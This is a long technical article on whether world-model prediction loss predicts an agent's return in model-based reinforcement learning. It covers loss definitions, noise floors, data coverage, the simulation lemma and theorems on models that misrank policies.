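# Whether World-Model Prediction Loss Predicts Task Performance in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning

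## What is world-model loss, and what would it mean for it to predict performance?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns, by trial and error, to act so that it collects as much reward as possible. Model-free methods learn good actions directly from experience. In model-based methods, the agent learns a world model, which predicts the next observation or state, and often the reward, from an action and the current observation or state. The agent uses those predictions to choose what to do. Model-based methods are attractive because trying an action in a model takes some computation, while trying it on a robot takes time and sometimes destroys the robot. *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (Chua et al., 2018) describes a model-based agent that matched the final performance of strong model-free methods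 on several simulated tasks. On one of them, the half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, it needed an eighth of the data that a leading model-free method did.

World-model loss is the prediction error that training minimizes, measured on a specified dataset. Task performance is the reward the agent collects or how often it succeeds. The loss is much easier to obtain, because every training step produces it without running the agent. Cheung and He (2026), in *One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance*, say that researchers routinely choose between saved versions of a model, and justify design changes, by one-step prediction loss alone. This practice assumes that a lower loss means a better agent. Testing that assumption requires specifying the loss, the data used to measure it, and what is being compared.

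### A point in a maze

*Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2025) uses a small task that can illustrate the basic terms. A point starts in the top left of a maze, seen from above, and has to reach a marker in the bottom right. The state is the information needed to work out what can happen next, here the point's position and velocity. An action is a push along the two axes. After each push, the environment returns a reward, which we will assume is 1 when the point reaches the marker and the episode ends, and 0 otherwise. The policy is the rule the agent uses to choose an action in each state.

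The return adds up the rewards of an episode, usually with a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that shrinks later ones:

$$R=\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}r_{t}$$

With $\gamma=0.997$, an agent that reaches the marker after 200 steps gets a return of about 0.55, and one that takes 400 steps gets about 0.30, so the discount favors shorter routes. Since the policy or the maze may be random, performance is the average return over many episodes. Some studies leave out the discount when they report results. Chen and colleagues, for example, use the plain sum of rewards as the episode score.

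An agent with a camera receives an image of the maze instead of coordinates. Its world model then usually works on a latent state, a list of numbers that a neural network called the encoder computes from the image. The training loop is the same for coordinates and images, and *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) presents it as the field's basic algorithm. The agent acts and stores what happened in a replay buffer, updates the model on that data, updates the policy with the model's help, and repeats.

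### Two ways to use a world model

One use of a world model is to plan at the moment of acting. The common search procedure is the cross-entropy method, and *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) gives its settings for a small world model that learns from pixels. With the point somewhere in the middle of the maze, the planner draws 300 random sequences of pushes from a bell curve centred on zero. For each sequence, the world model predicts the state after the first push, then predicts each later state from the previous prediction until the end of the horizon. A sequence scores well if its predicted end state is close to the goal in latent space (if the model predicts rewards, the planner adds those up instead). The planner keeps the 30 best sequences, shifts and narrows the bell curve to fit them, and draws 300 more. After 10 to 30 rounds, it uses the centre of the curve as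 the plan.

In LeWorldModel, the agent carries out its whole plan, five model steps long, before observing the environment again and replanning. With 30 rounds of planning, it rolls out 9,000 candidate sequences, or about 45,000 one-step predictions, for each plan it carries out. The agent in Chua and colleagues' work executes only the first action of each plan before replanning, which limits how far a bad prediction can lead it off course.

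The other use is imagination training, which the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) files under background planning. The best-known example is DreamerV3, the system that Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, ran on more than 150 tasks with one configuration. DreamerV3 does no search when it acts. A policy network, the actor, simply outputs an action, and all the use of the model happens beforehand:

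1. The agent takes a latent state from the replay buffer as a starting point.
2. The actor picks an action, and the world model predicts the next latent state, the reward, and whether the episode continues. This repeats over a horizon of 16 steps.
3. A further network, the critic, estimates how much return would follow from each imagined state, and the agent combines these estimates with the imagined rewards.
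4. Training makes actions more likely if they led to more return than the critic expected, and corrects the critic.

With DreamerV3's discount of 0.997, rewards matter on a scale of about 330 steps, twenty times the length of an imagined trajectory. The agent therefore relies on its critic to estimate most of the rewards in the far future. An agent with a good world model can still have a poor critic, and the world-model loss does not measure the critic's errors.

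### The losses

For a model $f_\theta$ that outputs a single next state, the natural loss is the squared error,

$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a,s')\sim D}\,\lVert s'-f_\theta(s,a)\rVert^{2},$$

where $s'$ is the state that really followed state $s$ and action $a$, and $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters. The subscript $D$ is the data. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, write it out as the states and actions that the data-collecting policy visits. People tend to drop it when they talk about "the loss", and a good deal of the trouble starts there.

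A model can also output a probability distribution over next states. Its loss is then the negative log-likelihood, $-\log p_\theta(s'\mid s,a)$, which is small when the model gave high probability to what happened. For a bell-shaped prediction with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, and leaving out constants, Chua and colleagues write it as

$$(\mu-s')^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(\mu-s')+\log\det\Sigma .$$

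The left-hand term measures the prediction error in units of the model's own uncertainty, and the right-hand term penalises a wide spread. If $\Sigma$ is fixed at one unit in every direction, the loss reduces to the squared error. If $\Sigma$ can vary, a model can lower its loss by adjusting only its spread, and a planner that uses only the model's best guess will still choose the same actions. A loss of zero has no special meaning, because a narrow enough curve has a density above 1 and so a negative loss.

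DreamerV3's loss is a weighted sum. At each step a recurrent state $h_t$ summarises the past, including the last action. The encoder computes a latent $z_t$ from $h_t$ and the actual observation $x_t$, with distribution $q(z_t\mid h_t,x_t)$. A dynamics predictor has to guess the same latent from $h_t$ alone, with distribution $p(z_t\mid h_t)$. The loss per step is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}}+\mathcal{L}_{\text{dyn}}+0.1\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{rep}},$$

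$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}}=-\ln p(x_t\mid z_t,h_t)-\ln p(r_t\mid z_t,h_t)-\ln p(c_t\mid z_t,h_t).$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}}$ is the loss for predicting the observation, the reward $r_t$ and the flag $c_t$ for whether the episode continues. The other two terms are both $\max(1,\mathrm{KL}[q\,\|\,p])$, where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the predictor's distribution is from the encoder's. They have the same value, but $\mathcal{L}_{\text{dyn}}$ trains the predictor, while $\mathcal{L}_{\text{rep}}$ trains the encoder to produce latents that are easier to predict.

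The "max" means that divergence below 1 nat (about 1.44 bits) stops counting, which keeps training from making the latents trivially predictable and uninformative. A latent consists of several categorical variables, and *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (2026) specifies that the floor applies to the sum of their divergences, so they share the one nat. The divergence terms in DreamerV3's loss therefore never contribute less than 1.1 per step, and once they reach that value, the loss curve doesn't show further gains in predicting the latents. The observation term measures reconstruction, because it scores a picture rebuilt from a latent that the encoder computed from the same picture. The forecasting error is in the divergence terms, so the total loss can fall because the rebuilt pictures got sharper, even if the forecasts didn't improve.

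Some models, such as LeWorldModel, predict latents instead of images. They minimise a latent-prediction loss, $\lVert\hat z_{t+1}-z_{t+1}\rVert^{2}$, the squared distance between the predicted latent and the one the encoder computes from the real next image. Because training changes the target as well as the prediction, this loss can fall without the model learning anything. Halving every latent cuts it to a quarter, and mapping every image to the same latent cuts it to zero. Maes and colleagues prevent this collapse by adding a term that pushes the latents toward a standard normal distribution. *VPFlow* (2026) reports that without such protection, training on latent prediction cut the error by one to eight orders of magnitude on four datasets but improved success on none of them. On one, the latents collapsed and success fell from 79.2% to zero.

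Even without collapse, each model's latent space has its own scale, so Cheung and He convert latent errors into physical units before comparing models. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026), a reproduction of LeWorldModel on a two-room navigation task, reports the model's error as a ratio to the error from assuming that nothing moves. A value below 1 means the model predicts better than that assumption.

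None of these formulas includes the task, except through the reward predictor in models that have one. The model is trained to maximise the likelihood of recorded transitions, but the controller uses it to pick actions that maximise expected reward. *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Lambert, Amos and colleagues, 2020) named this difference in objectives "objective mismatch" and reported experiments in which higher likelihood often did not bring higher reward.

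### Noise and model error

Even the best possible world model may have a loss above zero, because some events are random. If the maze has a gate that opens or stays shut with equal probability on every step, no model can predict it correctly each time, so the loss cannot fall below a certain level.

For the negative log-likelihood one can say exactly where the floor lies. Let $p$ be the true distribution of what happens next and $q$ the model's. Adding and subtracting $\log p$ gives

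$$\mathbb{E}_{p}[-\log q]=\mathbb{E}_{p}[-\log p]+\mathbb{E}_{p}\!\left[\log\frac{p}{q}\right]=H(p)+\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q).$$

$H(p)$ is the entropy of the environment, the part no model can remove. The divergence $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$ is zero if the model has the probabilities right and positive otherwise. In the terms of Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, these are the irreducible and the reducible loss. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) states the same identity and notes that the floor is precisely the loss of the best possible predictor. For the gate, in nats:

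| True chance that the gate opens | Model's probability | Loss | Irreducible noise | Model error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.204 | 0.693 | 0.511 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.325 | 0.325 | 0 |

A perfect model of a fair gate and a bad model of a biased one both have a loss of 0.693, so the loss alone can't distinguish them. Squared error splits in the same way, into the variance of the outcome and the squared distance between the model's guess and the true average. If "open" is coded as 1 and "shut" as 0, a perfect model of the fair gate still has an error of 0.25.

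Outside toy cases nobody knows $p$, so the floor has to be estimated. Henighan and colleagues trained increasingly large models, fitted a curve to their losses, and took the value where the curve levels off as the floor. For video, the fit against model size gave 1.01 nats per token and the fit against computing power gave 0.95, which is close enough to be useful. Researchers rarely make this estimate for reinforcement-learning agents.

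The reducible part of the loss has several causes. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) attributes prediction error to too little similar training data, randomness in the target, a model that lacks the necessary information or capacity, and an optimiser that failed to find the best fit. Randomness contributes to the floor, and the other three causes contribute mostly to the reducible part. What counts as random depends on the information available to the model. If a hidden timer controls the gate, its opening is random to a model given only the current image, but fully predictable to one that also keeps a memory of the last opening.

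The identity also shows when losses can be compared to judge model error. Averaged over a dataset, the entropy term depends only on the data, so if two models are scored on the same transitions, the difference in their losses equals the difference in their model error. If the transitions differ, the entropy no longer cancels, and a model whose agent passes the random gate can have a higher loss than one whose agent avoids it, even though both models are perfect.

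### Which data

By default, the loss is measured on the replay buffer, because training computes it there anyway. If the agent keeps acting, the buffer keeps changing, so losses measured far apart in training are computed on different data. Testing on held-out episodes collected by the same policies can show that a model has memorised its buffer, but not that it is wrong about places those policies never went. If no stored episode enters the left-hand corridor of the maze, the held-out episodes most likely don't either, and the model can be very wrong about that corridor and still have a low loss.

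Evaluation trajectories are real episodes that the current policy produces for testing. Chen and colleagues run four every 5,000 environment steps and average both the loss and the episode score over them to compare agents trained with and without data they collected themselves. This measures the loss on states the agent visits. However, each agent's policy produces different test data, so the noise no longer cancels when agents are compared.

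A planner uses the model to predict the outcomes of thousands of candidate action sequences, most of which it discards. Nobody performed these sequences, so there are no recorded outcomes to compare with the predictions. Checking the predictions requires a simulator that can be reset to the same state and run forward once per candidate. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (Tian, Wen and Li, 2026) shows a plan that reaches the goal according to the model but ends on the wrong side of a wall in the simulator, and nothing in the model's own predictions reveals the failure. Imagination training has the same problem, since the actor learns from trajectories that never took place.

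On any of these sets, one can measure one-step error, where each prediction starts from a real state, or rollout error, where the model has used its own predictions as inputs for several steps. Most training uses one-step error, but planning and imagination run the model for several steps, so their later predictions start from predicted states.

### Which comparison

Loss predicts performance if ranking a set of cases by loss also ranks them, roughly, by return. A rank correlation measures how well the two rankings agree, from 1 (the same order) through 0 (no relation) to −1 (the reverse order). The correlation depends heavily on which cases are compared.

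The model with the lowest prediction loss may not be the one that performs best. *$\varepsilon$-WM* (2026) compares eleven world models on a control task with failing joints, using the same cross-entropy planner for all of them, and finds a rank correlation of 0.75 between multi-step accuracy and return. That correlation is substantial, though it comes from one task. The shared planner is essential to the comparison because a change in planning can change performance without changing the model's loss. In *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?* (2026), success on a point maze rises from 77.1% with a single plan to 91.0% with replanning, although the model and its loss on any fixed dataset stay the same.

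The models being compared may be checkpoints, which are saved copies of one model at different stages of training on fixed data. Cheung and He continued training a released LeWorldModel on PushT, a task of pushing a block into place, with three random seeds. The first extra pass through the data cut one-step error by 32% and raised planning success from 90.0% to 94.4%. Over the fifteen checkpoints from that pass onward, the error kept falling on every seed, but its correlation with success was −0.01. Including the starting checkpoint changes the correlation to −0.88, almost entirely because of that early jump. With 50 trajectories per evaluation, their test cannot detect differences below about four to seven points, so it could have missed a small benefit from the later drops in error. Still, the loss distinguished the original model from the later checkpoints but did not help in choosing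 among them. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* reports a similarly mixed result for three checkpoints, which one-step error ranked correctly for nearby goals but not for distant ones.

Measurements of loss and performance over one agent's training are hard to interpret because the model, the buffer and the policy all change together. Two curves that both improve with time will correlate even if they are unrelated. The loss can even rise when the agent makes progress, as when the point first gets through the gate and starts filling the buffer with data from corridors the model has never seen.

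Finally, the cases may be moments of a single episode, as when someone wants to use a spike in the loss as a warning that the agent is about to fail. Chen and colleagues draw the loss as a heat map along the point's path for roughly this purpose. The noise floor differs from one step to the next, so 0.693 may be the lowest possible loss for predicting a coin flip at the gate, while the same loss a few steps later may mean that the agent has reached a state its model has not learned to predict.

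## When does a small prediction error guarantee good performance?

The correlations that Cheung and He measured hold for the models and tasks they tested. A guarantee would show that if a world model's error is below a certain size, the agent's return must be within a certain distance of the best achievable return. The basic result of this kind is the simulation lemma, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced in 2002 in work on exploration. It uses the error in predicting the next step to bound the error in predicting a policy's return.

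### The simulation lemma

We run the same policy $\pi$ in the real environment, with transition probabilities $P$, and in the world model, with transition probabilities $\hat P$. We assume for now that both have the same reward function. The policy's expected return is $J(\pi)$ in the real environment and $\hat J(\pi)$ in the model. The return that the model predicts from state $s$ onward is $\hat V(s)$, so $\hat J(\pi)=\hat V(s_0)$ for the starting state $s_0$. The average of $\hat V$ over the next states after action $a$ in state $s$ is $(P\hat V)(s,a)$ in the real environment and $(\hat P\hat V)(s,a)$ in the model.

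Inside the model, the value of a state is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state:

$$\hat V(s)=\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[r(s,a)+\gamma(\hat P\hat V)(s,a)\big].$$

This holds in every state, so it also holds in the state $s_t$ that the agent really reaches at step $t$. Rearranging it gives the expected reward there:

$$\mathbb{E}[r_t]=\mathbb{E}\big[\hat V(s_t)-\gamma(\hat P\hat V)(s_t,a_t)\big].$$

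Now multiply by $\gamma^t$ and add up all the steps. The left-hand side becomes $J(\pi)$. On the right, $\hat V(s_0)$ is $\hat J(\pi)$, and every later state satisfies $\mathbb{E}[\hat V(s_{t+1})]=\mathbb{E}[(P\hat V)(s_t,a_t)]$, because the real environment produced it. Pairing up the terms gives

$$J(\pi)-\hat J(\pi)=\sum_{t}\gamma^{t+1}\,\mathbb{E}\big[((P-\hat P)\hat V)(s_t,a_t)\big]=\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim d^{\pi}}\big[((P-\hat P)\hat V)(s,a)\big].$$

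Here $d^\pi$ is the distribution of states and actions that the policy visits in the real environment, with weight $(1-\gamma)\gamma^t$ on step $t$. *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, 2024) derives the lemma from this identity.

The identity is exact, and it has two useful features. Each prediction in it starts from a state the agent really reached, so one-step error is in principle enough. And the error counts only as far as it changes the predicted value. Suppose the model gives the maze's fair gate a 0.9 chance of opening. The contribution of that mistake is $(0.5-0.9)$ times the difference in $\hat V$ between an open gate and a shut one. If the gate leads nowhere useful, the two values are equal and the mistake costs nothing. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware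 Simulator Learning*, give the example of a television showing static in the background. A model that leaves out the static predicts the image badly but gets the return of every policy right. (Value-aware losses, which a later section covers, train the model on this weighted error directly.)

To get a bound, we need to measure how far apart $P$ and $\hat P$ are. The total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions, or the share of probability that the model puts on the wrong outcomes. For the gate it is 0.4. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, then $\hat V$ lies between 0 and $1/(1-\gamma)$, and misplacing a share $\delta$ of the probability can change the average of $\hat V$ by at most $\delta/(1-\gamma)$. So if the total variation distance averages $\delta$ over the states and actions the policy visits,

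$$|J(\pi)-\hat J(\pi)|\le\frac{\gamma\,\delta}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

The bounded reward limits how much one wrong next state can matter, and the discount keeps the sum over steps finite. The state has to contain everything that affects what happens next, or there would be no single $P(\cdot\mid s,a)$ to compare the model with. If the model also predicts rewards, with an error of up to $\varepsilon_R$ per step, the bound grows by $\varepsilon_R/(1-\gamma)$.

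### What a one per cent error allows

Suppose a model has a total variation error of 0.01 at every step. With a discount of 0.9, the maximum return is 10, and the lemma limits the error in the predicted return to 0.9. With a discount of 0.99, the maximum return is 100 and the limit is 99, which rules out almost nothing. The effective horizon, $1/(1-\gamma)$, is squared in the limit because a longer task gives the model more chances to be wrong and each error affects more future reward. Jiang describes the growth as linear because he measures the error as a fraction of the maximum return. On that scale, the limit rises from 9% to 99%.

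Some of this is an artefact of the proof. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, point out that the usual argument adds another $\delta$ of misplaced probability at every step, without limit. After 200 steps with $\delta=0.01$, it has misplaced 200% of the probability. They track the overlap between the real and the predicted distribution of states instead. At least a fraction $1-\delta$ of the overlap survives each step, so after 200 steps at least $0.99^{200}$, or 13%, is left. If the error is at most $\delta$ in every state, this gives

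$$|J(\pi)-\hat J(\pi)|\le\frac{1}{1-\gamma}-\frac{1-\varepsilon_R}{1-\gamma(1-\delta)}.$$

(Lobel and Parr write the error as the sum of absolute differences, which is twice $\delta$.) No smaller bound is possible, as a two-state example shows. In the real environment, the agent stays forever in a state with a reward of 1 per step. In the model, it has a probability $\delta$ at each step of moving to a state with zero reward, which it can never leave. The model's error therefore has the same effect as lowering the discount factor from $\gamma$ to $\gamma(1-\delta)$.

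For $\delta=0.01$ and a correct reward function, the two bounds are as follows. The last row uses DreamerV3's discount.

| Discount | Largest possible return | Classical bound | Tight bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.9 | 0.83 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 99 | 49.7 |
| 0.997 | 333 | 1,108 | 256 |

So far the policy has been the same in both worlds, but an agent uses its model to choose a policy. Let $\pi^*$ be the best policy in reality and $\hat\pi$ the best in the model. Then

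$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)=\big[J(\pi^*)-\hat J(\pi^*)\big]+\big[\hat J(\pi^*)-\hat J(\hat\pi)\big]+\big[\hat J(\hat\pi)-J(\hat\pi)\big].$$

The middle bracket is at most zero, because $\hat\pi$ is the best policy in the model. The other two brackets are prediction errors, one for each policy, so the agent can lose up to twice the bound. At a discount of 0.99 that is 99.5 out of 100, so even the tight lemma is no longer informative. *A Control Theory of Predictability in Latent World Models* (You, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves the same thing for a planner that scores each plan by how close it ends to the goal. The plan it picks ends farther from the goal than the best candidate by at most twice the largest error in predicted distance across all candidates.

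The dependence on the horizon is milder in some settings. In *Model-based RL as a Minimalist Approach to Horizon-Free and Second-Order Bounds*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) assume that the rewards in a trajectory sum to at most 1, as they do in the maze, and that the transition probabilities stay the same over time. They fit the model by maximum likelihood, then plan optimistically if the agent can still collect data and pessimistically if it can't. Their guarantees have no polynomial dependence on the horizon. But these guarantees describe how fast the agent improves with more data, and they don't ensure good performance from a model whose error stays at 1% per step.

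A low loss guarantees a high return only if the loss bounds a distance between the predicted and true dynamics that matters for value, that distance is small on the states reached by every policy being compared, and the horizon is short enough that the remaining error has little effect on the return. Each condition is hard to meet in practice.

### From the distance to the loss

Nobody can compute the total variation distance from recorded transitions, because each record shows one outcome and not the probabilities behind it. A log-likelihood loss gets around this through Pinsker's inequality:

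$$\mathrm{TV}(P,\hat P)\le\sqrt{\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,\hat P)}.$$

The divergence on the right is the reducible part of the loss, or excess loss. It must be at most $2\times0.01^2=0.0002$ nats to guarantee a total variation distance of at most 0.01. The inequality also holds for averages over states, so an average excess loss of 0.0002 nats is enough for the classical bound.

If the model gives the fair gate a 0.51 chance of opening, the distance is 0.01 and the loss rises only from 0.6931 to 0.6933. Henighan and colleagues made two estimates of the noise floor for video that differed by 0.06 nats per token, 300 times that increase. So in a noisy environment, you usually can't tell from a loss curve whether a model is accurate enough for the lemma to apply.

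Pinsker's inequality bounds the distance from above, but a high loss does not imply a large distance. Suppose the gate opens one time in a hundred and the model puts the chance at one in a million. The total variation distance is again 0.01, so the simulation lemma gives the same bound as for the fair gate, but the excess loss is 0.08 nats, about 400 times as large.

Many world models use squared error, which fits the lemma less well. If a gate is equally likely to be open or closed, the single guess with the lowest expected squared error is "half open", a state the gate is never in. The predicted and real outcomes don't overlap, so the total variation distance is 1, its maximum, even though this guess minimises the loss. Without randomness, any wrong prediction also gives a distance of 1, whether the model places the point a millimetre from where it ends up or at the other end of the maze.

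Jiang's way out is to assume that the predicted value is smooth, meaning that it differs by at most $L$ times the distance between two states. If the true next state is $f(s,a)$ and the predicted one is $\hat f(s,a)$, the identity gives

$$|J(\pi)-\hat J(\pi)|\le\frac{\gamma L}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{d^\pi}\lVert f(s,a)-\hat f(s,a)\rVert,$$

and now a small squared error does help. In linear control problems, where the next state is a linear function of the current one plus bell-shaped noise and the costs are quadratic, the value is a smooth function of the state. Jiang cites them as a case that works in both theory and practice.

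The bound is looser in the maze, where two points on opposite sides of a thin wall are millimetres apart but may be hundreds of steps apart for the agent, which makes $L$ enormous. The failed plan from Tian and colleagues ended on the wrong side of such a wall. Shrinking a latent space lowers the loss without any learning, but it doesn't improve the bound because $L$ grows by the same factor.

### Low error on past data

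The average in the simulation lemma is over the states that the policy in question visits. The loss is an average over the states in the data. Ross and Bagnell (2012), in *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, connect the two with a coverage factor,

$$c_\pi=\sup_{s,a}\frac{d^\pi(s,a)}{\nu(s,a)},$$

where $\nu$ is the distribution of the training data. It is the largest number of times more often that the policy visits some state and action than the data does. An average error over the policy's own states is at most $c_\pi$ times the average error over the data.

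Suppose one corridor of the maze makes up 0.1% of the data, and the model is completely wrong there and perfect everywhere else. Its average total variation error on the data is 0.001, ten times smaller than in the example above. If a new policy spends 20% of its time in the corridor, the coverage factor is at least 200 and the model's average error under that policy is 0.2. With a discount factor of 0.9, the classical bound is then 18, although the return cannot exceed 10. If the data contains no visits to the corridor, the coverage factor is infinite and the loss puts no limit on the error.

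For an agent that fits a model to a fixed dataset and then optimises a policy $\hat\pi$ in it, Ross and Bagnell compare the result with any other policy $\pi'$. With rewards between 0 and 1, their theorem becomes

$$J(\pi')-J(\hat\pi)\le\varepsilon_{\text{opt}}+(c_{\hat\pi}+c_{\pi'})\,\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\mathbb{E}_{\nu}\big[\mathrm{TV}(P,\hat P)\big],$$

where $\varepsilon_{\text{opt}}$ is how much better $\pi'$ does than $\hat\pi$ inside the model. They consider $c_{\pi'}$ unavoidable, since an agent can't expect to match a policy that lives where the data hardly goes. The real drawback is $c_{\hat\pi}$. Nobody knows $\hat\pi$ before the model exists, so a guarantee has to allow for every policy that the optimiser might return. Ross and Bagnell also expect the bad case to occur in practice, because a model with little data about a region can make it look better than it is and so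 attract the policy there (a later section takes up this selection of errors).

*When to Trust Your Model* (2019) divides the gap between predicted and real return into error from having a finite sample and error from the updated policy reaching states that the training data lacked. A held-out loss estimates only the sampling error. A real improvement is guaranteed only if the predicted return improves by more than the sum of the two errors.

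Ross and Bagnell's remedy is to keep collecting data, half with the current policy and half from a fixed exploration distribution, and to refit the model to all the data so far. This removes $c_{\hat\pi}$ from the guarantee and leaves only $c_{\pi'}$. Dann and colleagues propose choosing the model that minimises the largest gap between real and predicted return over all policies of interest, because a model that is very accurate on average can still be wrong about one transition that a policy learns to visit repeatedly.

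You et al. prove that a model can have zero error on its data and an arbitrarily large error on the states a planner considers, which is the infinite coverage factor in another form. They infer that the correlation between loss and success goes to zero once plans leave the data, but this doesn't follow from the proof, which shows only that some models have a low loss and fail. The networks that people actually train may well predict better just outside their data when they predict better inside it, and experiments are needed to find out whether they do.

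### Reversed rankings

An agent can do without accurate predictions of return as long as it ranks policies correctly. A model that underestimates every policy by 5 still picks the best one. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) builds a definition on this idea. A model is exploitable, relative to a task and a set of policies, if the set contains two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

$$J(\pi)>J(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad\hat J(\pi')>\hat J(\pi).$$

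The policy with the higher return in the real environment has the lower return in the model. The definition covers such a pair even if no one finds it, so it is broader than the usual sense of model exploitation, in which a policy or planner chooses actions that look good only because the model is wrong.

The main theorem concerns environments with finitely many states and actions. It applies to any set of policies that contains an open subset, which roughly means that the set includes some policy and every policy obtained by slightly changing its action probabilities. On such a set, a model is exploitable unless it ranks all the policies exactly as their real returns do, or all the policies have the same return in reality or in the model. The theorem covers the set of all stationary policies (those that don't depend on the time step). It also covers the set of all policies whose return is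 within a fixed margin of the best, so restricting the agent to good policies does not rule out exploitable models.

The proof depends on how the real and predicted returns change with the action probabilities. If some small change raises the real return and lowers the predicted one, the policies before and after it form a reversed pair. If no such change exists in the open subset, the two returns always rise and fall together there. Since each return is a ratio of polynomials in the action probabilities, this agreement extends to all policies, so both returns rank them the same way.

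The theorem is narrower than the paper's title suggests. Two rankings that differ either reverse at least one pair of policies or differ only in ties, where one ranks two policies equally and the other places one higher. The theorem rules out the second case. It doesn't address how large or how numerous the reversals are, or whether training would ever encounter one. Reversing two policies with returns of 50.001 and 50.002 is enough to make a model exploitable.

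To separate harmless reversals from serious ones, the paper adds a tolerance. A model is $\varepsilon$-exploitable if the set contains two policies with $J(\pi)-J(\pi')>\varepsilon$ and $\hat J(\pi')-\hat J(\pi)>\varepsilon$, so that both preferences are stronger than $\varepsilon$. Otherwise it is $\varepsilon$-unexploitable. The safe-horizon theorem then reads as follows. Let rewards lie in $[0,1]$, let $P$ and $\hat P$ be distinct, and let $\delta$ be the largest total variation distance between them over all states and actions. For any $\varepsilon>0$, define

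$$H(\varepsilon,\delta)=\frac{(1+\varepsilon)+\sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2+4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}.$$

Then the pair is $\varepsilon$-unexploitable on every policy set whenever $1/(1-\gamma)\le H(\varepsilon,\delta)$, and this bound is tight.

The proof is short. If a pair of policies violates the condition, adding its two inequalities gives

$$\big[J(\pi)-\hat J(\pi)\big]+\big[\hat J(\pi')-J(\pi')\big]>2\varepsilon.$$

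Each bracket is a prediction error for one policy, so it is at most Lobel and Parr's tight bound. That bound must therefore exceed $\varepsilon$. Setting the bound equal to $\varepsilon$ and solving for the horizon gives $H$.

With a one-step error of 0.01 and a tolerance of 1, the safe horizon is $(2+\sqrt{400})/2=11$ steps, which corresponds to a discount of about 0.91. The paper's simpler rule of keeping the horizon below $\sqrt{\varepsilon/\delta}$ gives 10. To reach a horizon of 100 with the same tolerance, the error must fall to about 0.0001. Guaranteeing an error that small through Pinsker's inequality requires an excess loss of about $2\times10^{-8}$ nats, nearly ten thousand times lower than the 11-step horizon requires.

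Within the safe horizon, the factor-of-two argument still limits the agent's loss of return to $2\varepsilon$. The tolerance $\varepsilon$ is not itself a limit, because the definition ignores pairs that the model misranks by less than $\varepsilon$, and an agent that takes the model's highest-ranked option will follow the wrong ranking however small the margin.

In the example that proves the bound is tight, a 1% model error roughly halves the return. In reality, one action keeps the agent in a rewarding state, and another carries a 1% risk per step of leaving it forever. The model has the two actions swapped. With a discount of 0.99, the policy that is optimal in the model collects a return of about 50 in reality, while the other policy collects 100. This mistake would be easy to catch with a log-likelihood loss, though, because the model gives zero probability to an exit that sometimes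 happens, and a single recorded exit makes the loss infinite.

In less contrived cases, the damage can be much smaller than the theorem allows. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* computes the largest tolerance at which some small three-state models are still exploitable, using a discount of 0.9 and a one-parameter family of policies. A model with a total variation error of 0.81 was exploitable up to a tolerance of 0.66, against a guarantee of 8.79. A model with a smaller error, 0.64, misranked policies much more severely and was exploitable up to 4.35, against a guarantee of 8.52. A third model, which mixed 30% pure chance into the real probabilities, had an error of 0.14 and ranked every policy in the family correctly. A few hand-picked models are little evidence about averages, but they show that the size of the error doesn't determine how badly a model misranks policies.

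### Dynamics error and reward error

When a model also predicts rewards, its mistakes about the reward and about the dynamics affect the return differently. Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026), in *On Training in Imagination*, separate them for environments without randomness. They assume that the dynamics, the reward and the policy are all smooth, with constants $L_f$, $L_r$ and $L_\pi$ that limit how much each output can change per unit of change in its input. If $\varepsilon_{\text{dyn}}$ and $\varepsilon_{\text{rew}}$ are the largest one-step errors in the predicted state and reward, and $\gamma L_f(1+L_\pi)<1$, then

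$$|J(\pi)-\hat J(\pi)|\le\frac{\varepsilon_{\text{rew}}}{1-\gamma}+\frac{\gamma L_r(1+L_\pi)}{(1-\gamma)\big(1-\gamma L_f(1+L_\pi)\big)}\,\varepsilon_{\text{dyn}}.$$

A reward error affects only the step where it occurs, but a dynamics error puts the imagined agent in the wrong state, which affects all its later rewards. At each step, the distance between the real and imagined states can grow by a factor of $L_f(1+L_\pi)$, because the dynamics can magnify it and the policy responds to the wrong state. *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (2026) derives a similar result for a fixed sequence of actions. Without discounting, and with dynamics that don't magnify errors, dynamics errors can make the error in the return grow with the square of the number of steps, while reward errors can make it grow only linearly.

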